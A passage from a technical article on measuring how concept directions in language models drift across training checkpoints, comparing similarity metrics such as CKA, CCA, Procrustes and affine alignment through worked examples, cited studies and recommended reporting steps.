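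To find out when the model learned particular kinds of information, they also trained separate networks to predict only a word's part of speech, its semantic category or the topic of its article. They then used SVCCA to compare the language model with each of these networks at every epoch. The model became similar to the part-of-speech network early, while its similarity to the topic network was lower and took longest to stabilize.

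Saphra and Lopez's controls show that a raw SVCCA score is hard to interpret. Two language models with the same architecture and training data but different random initializations reached a maximum similarity of only about 0.64, so the researchers didn't expect any other comparison to exceed that. Networks trained on randomly shuffled tags still scored above zero, and for topic, they scored higher than the network trained on the real tags.

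By contrast, the accuracy of ordinary probes hardly changed during training. Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. But the two results are compatible, since a word's part of speech could stay equally easy to read from the layer while the rest of the layer changed.

CCA can also compare a layer with a single column of numbers, such as 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. This gives one canonical correlation, whose square is the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on the activations explains. Raghu and colleagues similarly compared an image classifier's layers with its output score for each of five classes, and found that information about fire trucks appeared in earlier layers than information about dog breeds. Used this way, CCA measures a single concept, but it amounts to refitting a probe, so it doesn't show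 where the concept's direction points.

### How CKA works

For centered activations, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖X_sᵀX_t‖² / (‖X_sᵀX_s‖ · ‖X_tᵀX_t‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues explain it by way of the n × n table K_s = X_sX_sᵀ, which holds the dot product between every pair of inputs' activations. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in K_s and K_t. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It is 1 when the tables are proportional, and a common rotation leaves both tables unchanged.

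The table also contains every angle between concept directions. A difference in means is v = Xᵀc, where c depends only on the labels, so for two concepts a and b,

v_a · v_b = c_aᵀ K c_b

If CKA is exactly 1, the cosine between any two concepts labelled on those inputs, such as "evil" and "impolite", must be the same at both checkpoints. This guarantee weakens quickly as CKA falls below 1.

### Losing one dimension out of 100

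Imagine activations with 100 independent dimensions, one with a variance of 10 and the rest with a variance of 1. "Evil" lies along one of the small dimensions. Between checkpoints, training replaces that dimension with random noise of the same variance and changes nothing else. No probe can now detect "evil", frozen or refitted. With plenty of examples, CKA is

(10² + 98) / (10² + 99) = 198/199 ≈ 0.995

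The mean canonical correlation is 0.99, because 99 of the correlations are 1 and the other is 0.

If training instead replaces the large dimension, "evil" is unchanged and its raw cosine is 1, but CKA falls to 99/199, or about 0.50. CKA is therefore lower when the concept is preserved than when it is lost. Mean CCA is 0.99 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

The table adds three more cases and a Procrustes similarity, which is the cosine between the two whole activation matrices after the best rotation.

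| What training does | CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaces one small dimension with noise | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Replaces the large dimension with noise | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Replaces all 99 small dimensions, when the large one has variance 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Makes one of 100 equal dimensions ten times longer | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Moves "evil" toward "impolite" in 100 equal dimensions, raising their cosine from 0 to 0.8 | 0.994 | 1.00 | 0.998 |

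In the third case, CKA stays at 0.99 even though only one dimension survives. In the fourth, CKA falls to 0.20 although the activations have lost no information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes more generally that unequal scaling and duplicated features can lower CKA between networks that compute the same thing. In the last case, all three scores nearly or completely miss the shear that an affine map hides.

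Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the general rule. If λᵢ is the variance of principal component i and noise replaces component k, then

CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²

Procrustes similarity follows the same formula without the squares. A component with 10 times the variance of another therefore has 100 times the effect on CKA but 10 times the effect on Procrustes similarity. Cloos and colleagues tested this on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains by replacing one component at a time, and the scores closely matched the predictions.

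The rule also shows how large a concept must be for its loss to lower CKA noticeably. If the activations have an effective dimensionality (participation ratio) of 20, a component must account for about 2.2% of the total variance for its complete disappearance to lower CKA by even 0.01. Most concepts that people monitor probably account for much less than that in ordinary text.

### Tests on trained models

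Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a deletion as detectable if, according to the metric, it changed the activations more than retraining BERT from a different random start did. They also measured how well a linear probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With all 768 components of the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

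| Metric | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe had already lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when CKA first registered a change. Ding and colleagues conclude that CKA detects changes only in roughly the top ten components.

PWCCA did best here but failed a different test. It measured layer 7 of one BERT as further from layer 7 of a second BERT than from any other layer of the first, even though the two layers do much the same thing. CKA was best at distinguishing layers, and Procrustes distance ranked between CKA and PWCCA. Ding and colleagues suspect that different random initializations mostly change the minor components, and that CCA gives those too much weight.

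Checkpoints of one run share a random initialization, so this failure matters less for drift. However, minor components left over from initialization might persist and keep CCA scores high while important concepts move. The results from Morcos and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the directions they considered noise were the ones that kept changing. CCA could therefore make checkpoints look either too similar or too different, depending on whether the minor components persist or change.

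Ding and colleagues also tested how well each metric's distances matched differences in what the models could do. When they deleted components from ten BERT models, the rank correlation between distance and lost probe accuracy was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they compared different layers on the same film-review task, the correlation was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for PWCCA. Procrustes was close to the best metric in both tests. But no metric closely matched differences in how models handled unusual questions about numbers, where the correlations were 0.12 or lower.

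To test whether the metrics could give misleadingly high scores, Cloos and colleagues adjusted random numbers until they scored as similar to the monkey recordings as possible. In one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while the adjusted numbers still held less information than the recordings about whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. A high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

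*Contravariance Theory* argues that high linear CKA implies high similarity under a scaled version of Procrustes. This is true when CKA is exactly 1. But in the third case in the table, CKA is 0.99 and the best rotation gives a similarity of only 0.50, so any guarantee must be weak unless CKA is extremely close to 1 or the variance is fairly even.

### A few extreme inputs

CKA is also very sensitive to extreme inputs, because the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself grows with the square of the vector's length, and CKA squares that dot product. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, took 10,000 activations from an image model and moved 2% of them in random directions. As they moved these activations further, CKA between the original and altered sets fell almost to zero, even though the other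 98% were identical. SVCCA and PWCCA also fell, but less.

In language models, CKA may mostly measure the growth or shrinkage of massive activations, so it helps to compute CKA with and without the tokens that have them.

Soares and colleagues propose a score based on the order of distances between activations instead of their size. They take three inputs at random and check whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. Their triplet index is the share of triples for which the answer is the same in both sets of activations. Unrelated activations score about 0.5, whatever their dimension or sample size. If two sets of activations match perfectly and 2% of the inputs then move in one of them, 0.98³, or about 94%, of the triples are unaffected, so the index can't fall much below 0.94. When they tracked an image model through training, its index relative to the final model rose from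 about 0.5 to 1.

The triplet index is easier to interpret than CKA, but it still describes the whole space. Losing one small dimension out of 100 barely changes the distances between inputs, so it would reverse few comparisons.

### Too few examples

With fewer than about 2d examples, some canonical correlations equal 1 whatever the data are. Each checkpoint's centered activations on n examples usually span d dimensions of the same (n − 1)-dimensional space. If 2d is more than n − 1, the two spans must share at least 2d − n + 1 dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a correlation of 1. With d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, at least 3,193 of the 4,096 correlations equal 1, so the mean is at least 0.78 even for unrelated activations. SVCCA reduces the problem by keeping fewer components, but it still needs more than twice as many examples as components. Even with 100,000 independent examples,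 unrelated activations in 4,096 dimensions have a mean canonical correlation of about 0.17, the same as the chance level for Procrustes.

Plain CKA is biased upward too. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices. When both have d equally variable dimensions, the expected score is about

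d / (d + n + 1)

With d = 4,096, two unrelated sets of activations score about 0.91 on 400 examples, 0.50 on 4,096 and 0.04 on 100,000. If the variance is uneven, the participation ratio k replaces d, which makes the bias much smaller in practice: about 0.05 for k = 20 and 400 examples. But k can change during training. If k is 20 at two early checkpoints and 200 at two late ones, the chance score on 400 examples rises from 0.05 to 0.33, and this alone could make the late pair look more alike than the early pair.

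The bias comes from the diagonals of K_s and K_t, which compare each input with itself. These entries are always positive, so they add to the score even when the rest of the two tables have nothing in common. The debiased version sets both diagonals to zero and then centers each table with

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2))

for i ≠ j, where rᵢ is the sum of row i and T is the sum of the whole table. The diagonal of K̃ stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between K̃_s and K̃_t, and can be slightly negative. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled brain recordings so that they no longer matched the images an artificial network had seen, plain CKA hardly changed, while the debiased version fell to about zero.

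The same problem affects language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a model's activations raised plain CKA but not debiased CKA. Plain CKA could therefore make a checkpoint with noisier activations look more similar to another one. Debiased CKA still has some bias if researchers record only a sample of the neurons (*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, 2025), but this doesn't affect comparisons between checkpoints, where they can record every coordinate.

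Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any metric. They compute 200 scores with shuffled rows, as in the shuffled baseline for Procrustes, and find the level τ that only 5% of them exceed. The calibrated score is (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. If τ is 0.91, for example, a CKA of 0.95 becomes 0.44. When they applied this to a published claim that image and language models grow more alike as they improve, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

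They also warn against reporting the best match among many pairs of layers, since with enough pairs some will score high by chance. Studies of drift can avoid this by choosing the layer in advance.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found linear CKA very stable across random subsets of 10,000 images. This stability doesn't rule out bias, because subsets of equal size all have about the same bias.

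### When changing the metric makes little difference

These weaknesses don't invalidate every study that used CKA or SVCCA. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) rechecked a claim, based largely on CKA, that image classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading images develop similar activations. On the original dataset, ImageNet, three other metrics agreed with CKA, including Procrustes and one that only compared each image's nearest neighbours. The trend mostly disappeared on two other image datasets, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of metric. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) similarly found that both SVCCA and CKA grouped recurrent networks by their architecture.

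Both studies compared whole networks that differed in major ways, which is what these metrics are for. Agreement at that scale is weak evidence about a single concept, because in the 100-dimensional example, all three metrics showed almost no change when "evil" disappeared.

### From whole spaces to sets of concepts

The calculation behind CCA is more useful for concepts when it compares the spans of many concept directions instead of whole layers. Suppose we have directions for 20 concepts at each of two checkpoints. We put them into the columns of two d × 20 matrices, V_s and V_t, and find orthonormal bases Q_s and Q_t for their column spaces. The singular values of Q_sᵀQ_t are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spans. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one span and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle when each vector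 must also be orthogonal to the first vector chosen from its span, and so on.

If all 20 angles are small, the concepts still occupy the same part of the activation space. For two random 20-dimensional spans in 4,096 dimensions, none of the angles' cosines would be much above 0.14. A common rotation changes the angles, because the spans lie in the activation space. We can remove this effect by first applying to V_s a rotation fitted on neutral text.

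Principal angles don't detect movement within the span. If "evil" and "impolite" swapped directions, every angle would still be zero. The angles are also unreliable when two directions are nearly parallel. If "evil" and "impolite" have a cosine of 0.95, the component of one perpendicular to the other is only 31% of its full length, and noise can easily change that component's direction. One of the principal angles may then be large even though neither concept moved much. Computing the angles between spans estimated from two halves of the data at the same checkpoint shows how large they get from noise alone.

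Another approach is to compare the two checkpoints' tables of cosines between every pair of concept directions, which for twenty concepts means 190 cosines per checkpoint. This applies Kornblith and colleagues' idea of comparing similarity tables, with concepts in place of inputs. It needs no fitted map between the checkpoints, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change the result.

The two methods have different blind spots. Assume that all the concepts start at right angles to each other:

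| What happens | Principal angles | Cosines between concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Evil" moves toward "impolite" within their shared plane | All stay at 0° | One rises |
| "Evil" turns 90 degrees to a direction unrelated to any other concept | One becomes 90° | No change |
| The whole space rotates | Generally grow | No change |

The second case is a serious gap in the cosine table, because 20 concepts leave thousands of dimensions into which the "evil" direction can move undetected. Adding more concepts helps, especially ones closely related to "evil".

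Related concepts also help show which concept moved. If the cosine between "evil" and "impolite" rises from 0 to 0.8, either one could have moved toward the other. Suppose a third concept, "cruel", starts with a cosine of 0.7 with "evil" and 0 with "impolite", and doesn't move. If "evil" moved, its cosine with "cruel" falls from 0.7 to 0.42. If "impolite" moved, its cosine with "cruel" rises from 0 to 0.56, and the cosine between "evil" and "cruel" stays at 0.7.

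Looking at the individual cosines is better than reducing the table to one score. If 20 concepts start at right angles to each other and one pair's cosine rises to 0.8, the cosine between the full tables before and after the change is still 0.97, which hides the change almost as much as CKA does.

The table can also look too stable if the concepts share examples, as with the harmfulness categories whose mutual cosines settled early in OLMo 3. Computing each direction with its own set of negative examples reduces this problem.

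Noise can create a false trend as well. Suppose the true cosine between two concepts is always 0.5, but the cosine between each estimated direction and its true direction rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training. The measured cosine between the concepts then rises from about 0.25 to 0.45, as if they were moving closer together. The split-half correction works here too, provided the two concepts' directions come from separate examples.

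## What does it mean when the metrics disagree?

Two metrics can give very different scores for the same pair of checkpoints without either being wrong, because each ignores different kinds of change. To interpret a disagreement, it helps to construct examples where we know what changed and compute every metric on them.

### Two changes with known answers

Suppose the activations have 100 dimensions, each carrying one concept. The concepts vary independently, each with variance 1, and there is enough data to ignore noise. One concept is "evil" and another is "impolite".

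In Case A, the 100 axes are paired into 50 planes, and training rotates the whole space by turning each plane 45 degrees. The cosine between every vector and its original direction is then cos 45°, or 0.71. Procrustes recovers this rotation exactly, so every aligned cosine is 1. Affine alignment, CCA and CKA also give 1, because a rotation shared by all vectors doesn't affect them.

In Case B, "evil" turns 60 degrees toward "impolite" and the other 99 concepts stay where they are. In the plane of the two concepts, "evil" goes from (1, 0) to (0.50, 0.87) and "impolite" stays at (0, 1). The raw cosine between checkpoints is 0.50 for "evil" and 1.00 for "impolite".

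Procrustes has to choose one angle θ for the whole plane. Because the two concepts have equal variance, the best θ maximizes

cos(60° − θ) + cos θ

The maximum is at θ = 30°. As in the earlier shear example, Procrustes splits the movement evenly, so both aligned cosines are cos 30°, or 0.87. The change is an invertible linear map, so affine alignment and CCA both give 1.

For CKA, after dividing the matrix products by the number of examples, the squared entries of X_sᵀX_t add up to 100, and ‖X_sᵀX_s‖ is √100 = 10. At the new checkpoint, the covariance entries for the two concepts are 0.25, 0.43, 0.43 and 1.75. Their squares add up to 3.5, and the other 98 concepts add 1 each, so ‖X_tᵀX_t‖ is √101.5 ≈ 10.07. CKA is therefore 100 / (10 × 10.07), or 0.993.

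| Score | Case A, every concept | Case B, "evil" | Case B, "impolite" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw cosine, difference in means | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Raw cosine, probe weights | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Aligned cosine after Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Aligned cosine after an affine map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean CCA, whole space | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CKA, whole space | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

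SVCCA also gives a score of 1 in Case A. In Case B, its 99% rule drops one component at each checkpoint. At most one of the remaining 99 correlations can then fall below 1, so the score is at least 0.99.

After the change in Case B, the first coordinate still depends only on "evil", at half its old strength, so a refitted "evil" probe points the same way as before. The second coordinate now contains some "evil" as well as "impolite". A refitted "impolite" probe has to subtract the "evil" part, which turns its weights by 60 degrees. A study using difference in means would report that "evil" moved, while a study using probes would report that "impolite" did.

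In this example, the frozen probes' results match the drift measured from the probe weights. The old "evil" probe still ranks every input correctly, although its scores have halved and its threshold is now wrong. The old "impolite" probe's scores correlate at only 0.76 with "impolite", even though that concept's difference in means did not change.

The Procrustes scores split evenly because the two concepts have equal variance. If "impolite" varies ten times as much as "evil" in the text used for alignment, the best rotation is only 4.7 degrees, and the aligned cosines are 0.57 for "evil" and 0.997 for "impolite". If "evil" varies ten times as much, the scores swap. Procrustes therefore makes the concept with more variance look stable, whichever one moved.

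Pulling the rotation toward the identity helps in Case B but hurts in Case A. With k = 1 (the variance of one concept), the score for "evil" in Case B falls to 0.69, closer to its raw cosine, and the score for "impolite" rises to 0.97. But in Case A, the fitted rotation is 22.5 degrees instead of 45, and every aligned cosine falls to 0.92.

### Errors in each direction

Noise, outliers and limited data also affect measurements on real checkpoints. The table lists the main errors for each metric, with a control that can detect each one.

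| Metric | What makes a direction look too stable | Control | What makes it look too unstable | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw cosine | Shared estimation errors; one huge dimension | Use opposite halves of the examples; drop that dimension | A common rotation; independent noise | Compare unrelated concepts; measure split-half reliability |
| Aligned cosine after Procrustes | Fitting on the concept's own examples or on too few tokens | Fit on neutral text; shuffle the pairs | Too little variation along the concept; another concept moving nearby | Fit on two halves of the text; check both raw cosines |
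| Aligned cosine after an affine map | A shear that the map absorbs; overfitting | Report the map's stretch factors; score on held-out text | A penalty that shrinks weak dimensions | Test the method on two identical checkpoints |
| CCA and SVCCA | Too few examples; a concept that is one of many components | Shuffle the rows; test the concept directly | Changes in minor components; for SVCCA, dropping useful ones | Vary the share of variance kept |
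| CKA | A concept with little variance; too few examples | Test the concept directly; use debiased CKA | Growth of one dimension; irrelevant noise | Recompute without outliers; compare halves of the data |
| Cosines between concepts | A concept turning away from the whole set; shared examples | Report its own raw cosine; use separate negative examples | Noisier estimates at one checkpoint | Correct with split-half reliability |

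CKA can greatly understate how similar two representations are. *Contravariance Theory* constructs two networks whose next layers give identical outputs, yet the CKA between their hidden layers is 2M/(M² + 1), where M can be arbitrarily large. At M = 100, CKA is 0.02.

Noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical sets of activations reduces it to roughly √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions the original activations use and P is the number of inputs. With k = 20 and P = 2,000, that is about 0.1. Noise can also raise plain CKA when there are few examples, so a change in CKA is hard to interpret without knowing whether the noise changed too.

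### Low raw cosine, high aligned cosine

A shared rotation produces this pattern, but so does Case B, where "evil" scores 0.50 before Procrustes and 0.87 after. Even an aligned cosine of 1 doesn't show that the whole space rotated. A rotation could turn "evil" 90 degrees into a dimension the model hadn't been using and leave the other 99 concepts in place. The aligned cosine and CKA would then both be 1, as in Case A.

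The raw cosines of other concepts help most here. If the cosines of 20 unrelated concepts have all fallen to about 0.7, a common rotation is likely, especially if the angles between the concepts have stayed the same. If those cosines are still near 1, "evil" moved on its own.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses CKA to interpret low cosines between the activations of two models. It points out that if training had only rotated the space, CKA would stay near 1 no matter how far the cosine fell. But a CKA near 1 doesn't show that training only rotated the space, because CKA is also near 1 in Case B.

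### High score only after affine alignment

If a rotation recovers part of the old direction and an affine map recovers nearly all of it, training stretched or sheared the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found roughly this pattern for probes. The pattern doesn't show whether a few outlier dimensions grew, one concept moved toward another, or many small changes added up.

The stretch factors of the affine map can narrow this down. In Case B, 98 of them are exactly 1 and the other two are 1.37 and 0.37, so the change is confined to one plane. Factors spread widely around 1 would suggest a change across the whole space, provided they stay similar when the map is refit on a second sample of text.

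It is risky to conclude much from which map performs better in a single setup. Shire and Kim predicted that Procrustes would restore a frozen probe's false-alarm rate better than ridge regression in at least five of seven model pairs, and it did. But when they compared probes that could use any layer, Procrustes did better in six of the seven pairs with one regularization setting and in only two with another.

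### High CKA, low aligned cosine

When CKA is high but the aligned cosine is low, the concept usually accounts for too little variance to affect CKA, so the two scores don't conflict. The concept's direction may have moved, but the low cosine could also come from a noisy estimate or a poorly fitted rotation. If the controls in the table rule out both, the aligned cosine is better evidence about the concept than CKA.

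*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) tries to make CKA more specific to a concept. It computes the distance 1 − CKA between a base model and a fine-tuned one, separately for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and divides the harmful distance by the harmless one. In layers 20 to 26 of a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.45 to 2.27, so the activations for harmful prompts had changed more. Some early layers had similar ratios, but both distances were tiny there (below 0.035), and the paper treats those ratios as noise.

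However, this ratio can't replace a concept direction, because CKA subtracts each set's own mean, which removes the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The difference-in-means vector could turn by any angle without changing either distance, as long as the variation within each set stayed the same.

Low CKA with a high aligned cosine often comes from growth in one large dimension. A quick way to check is to remove that dimension and recompute CKA.

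### Every score is high

Agreement among metrics is weaker evidence than it seems if they are all insensitive to the same change. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compared networks that recognize handwritten digits, some of them trained so that their neurons formed groups with sharp preferences for particular digits. CKA similarity to ordinary networks was 0.976 with or without this training, and the Procrustes score fell only from 0.950 to 0.941, but a measure of how the neurons were organized fell from 0.958 to 0.502. CKA and Procrustes are unaffected by rotations, so they can't detect which neurons carry the information. Within one run, raw cosines might detect such a change.

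The method itself can also produce high cosines. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* matched each feature in one Pythia model's dictionary to the most similar feature in another's, and the average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 across most of the network. But without alignment, one model's dictionary often failed on the other's activations. McCann concludes that the directions that write features line up across models, while those that detect them don't.

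This explanation seems incomplete, because a random rotation should have separated the writing directions as well. With about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions, the best match for a randomly rotated feature would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The cosines may have been high because the dictionaries started training from the same random values and many features stayed close to them. Using the dictionary on new activations revealed a failure that the cosines did not show.

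### Benchmarks for similarity metrics

Several studies grade metrics against known answers, though none follows a single concept direction through one training run. The largest, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), evaluates 24 metrics on 14 kinds of network for text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether differences in activations match differences in accuracy or individual predictions. Three check whether a metric can group models by how they were trained: with random labels, misleading shortcuts in the data, or altered inputs. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

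No metric ranked first in every domain of the benchmark. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Even within language, the results depended on the test. One test grouped BERT models by how much randomness was in the film-review labels they had learned. The average aligned cosine between activations separated these groups almost perfectly (0.99 out of 1), while CKA scored 0.59. Procrustes distance scored 0.86 on the original activations but only 0.49 when both matrices were first scaled to the same norm. The benchmark uses only the last hidden layer, and concept directions often come from the middle of a model.

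*Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well metrics separate families of models, using d′, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their spread. A method that compares distances between inputs scored highest, at 3.95. Procrustes scored 3.03, and linear prediction, which is close to affine alignment, scored 2.02. Linear prediction's lower score fits Case B, where the most flexible map hid the most change.

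Ding and colleagues ran what may be the closest test to drift. They took 100 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT and compared the distances between their activations with their differences in accuracy on deliberately tricky sentence pairs. The rank correlations between the two were 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. These models share a starting point, as checkpoints do, but each comes from the end of a separate fine-tuning run.

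One could benchmark drift metrics by applying a known rotation or shear to real activations from one checkpoint, adding realistic noise, and testing which metrics recover the true movement of each concept.

The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of metric. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, studied vowels, whose true arrangement can be measured from the sound itself. They measured how much better trained speech models recover this arrangement than simple audio features do. The advantage was about 0.05, but estimates from two random choices of five English vowel categories differed by 0.146 on average. CKA, Procrustes and a distance-based metric ranked all 27 representations similarly, with correlations of at least 0.94. Without the untrained and image-based controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

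In the same study, merging 28 vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. If early checkpoints behave like weak models, broad concepts could make them look closer to the final model than they are. Picking each model's best layer accounted for 46% of the trained models' reported advantage, which supports fixing the layer in advance.

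### How to report drift

A report of drift should let readers tell apart the explanations above. These steps cover the main ones:

1. Fix the texts, layer and token position in advance, and run the same texts through every checkpoint. Publish the texts, and state whether the direction is a difference in means or a set of probe weights.
2. Measure split-half reliability at each checkpoint, keeping related prompts in the same half. Give the cosine both with and without the correction for noise.
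3. State the normalization, including whether each checkpoint uses its own values or all share one set. Repeat the main result without the largest dimensions.
4. Give the raw cosine for every pair of checkpoints, with each checkpoint's token count. Include the same cosines for at least 20 unrelated concepts, and a chance baseline from random splits of neutral text.
5. Fit a rotation and an affine map on neutral text, using far more tokens than dimensions, and measure their explained variance on held-out text. Give both aligned cosines, the score with shuffled pairs, and the affine map's stretch factors.
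6. Run at least one functional test that matches how people will use the direction.

High split-half reliability doesn't show that the direction represents the right concept, so it is also worth testing the direction on reworded examples.

For monitoring, the functional test should apply a frozen probe to new labelled examples and report both the AUROC and the false-alarm rate at the original threshold. A shift in the mean activation can change that false-alarm rate. In seven model pairs, Shire and Kim improved the false-alarm rate by updating the mean and spread used to standardize the activations, and updating the mean alone gave about 76% of the improvement.

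Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide a good template for testing steering. They tested their vectors on 20 neutral prompts that weren't used to build the vectors, with 10 continuations per prompt and a norm-scaled dose. A drift study should also steer with random vectors and with the vector recomputed at the later checkpoint. An old vector that works half as well as the recomputed one has lost some of its effectiveness, even if it clearly beats a random one.
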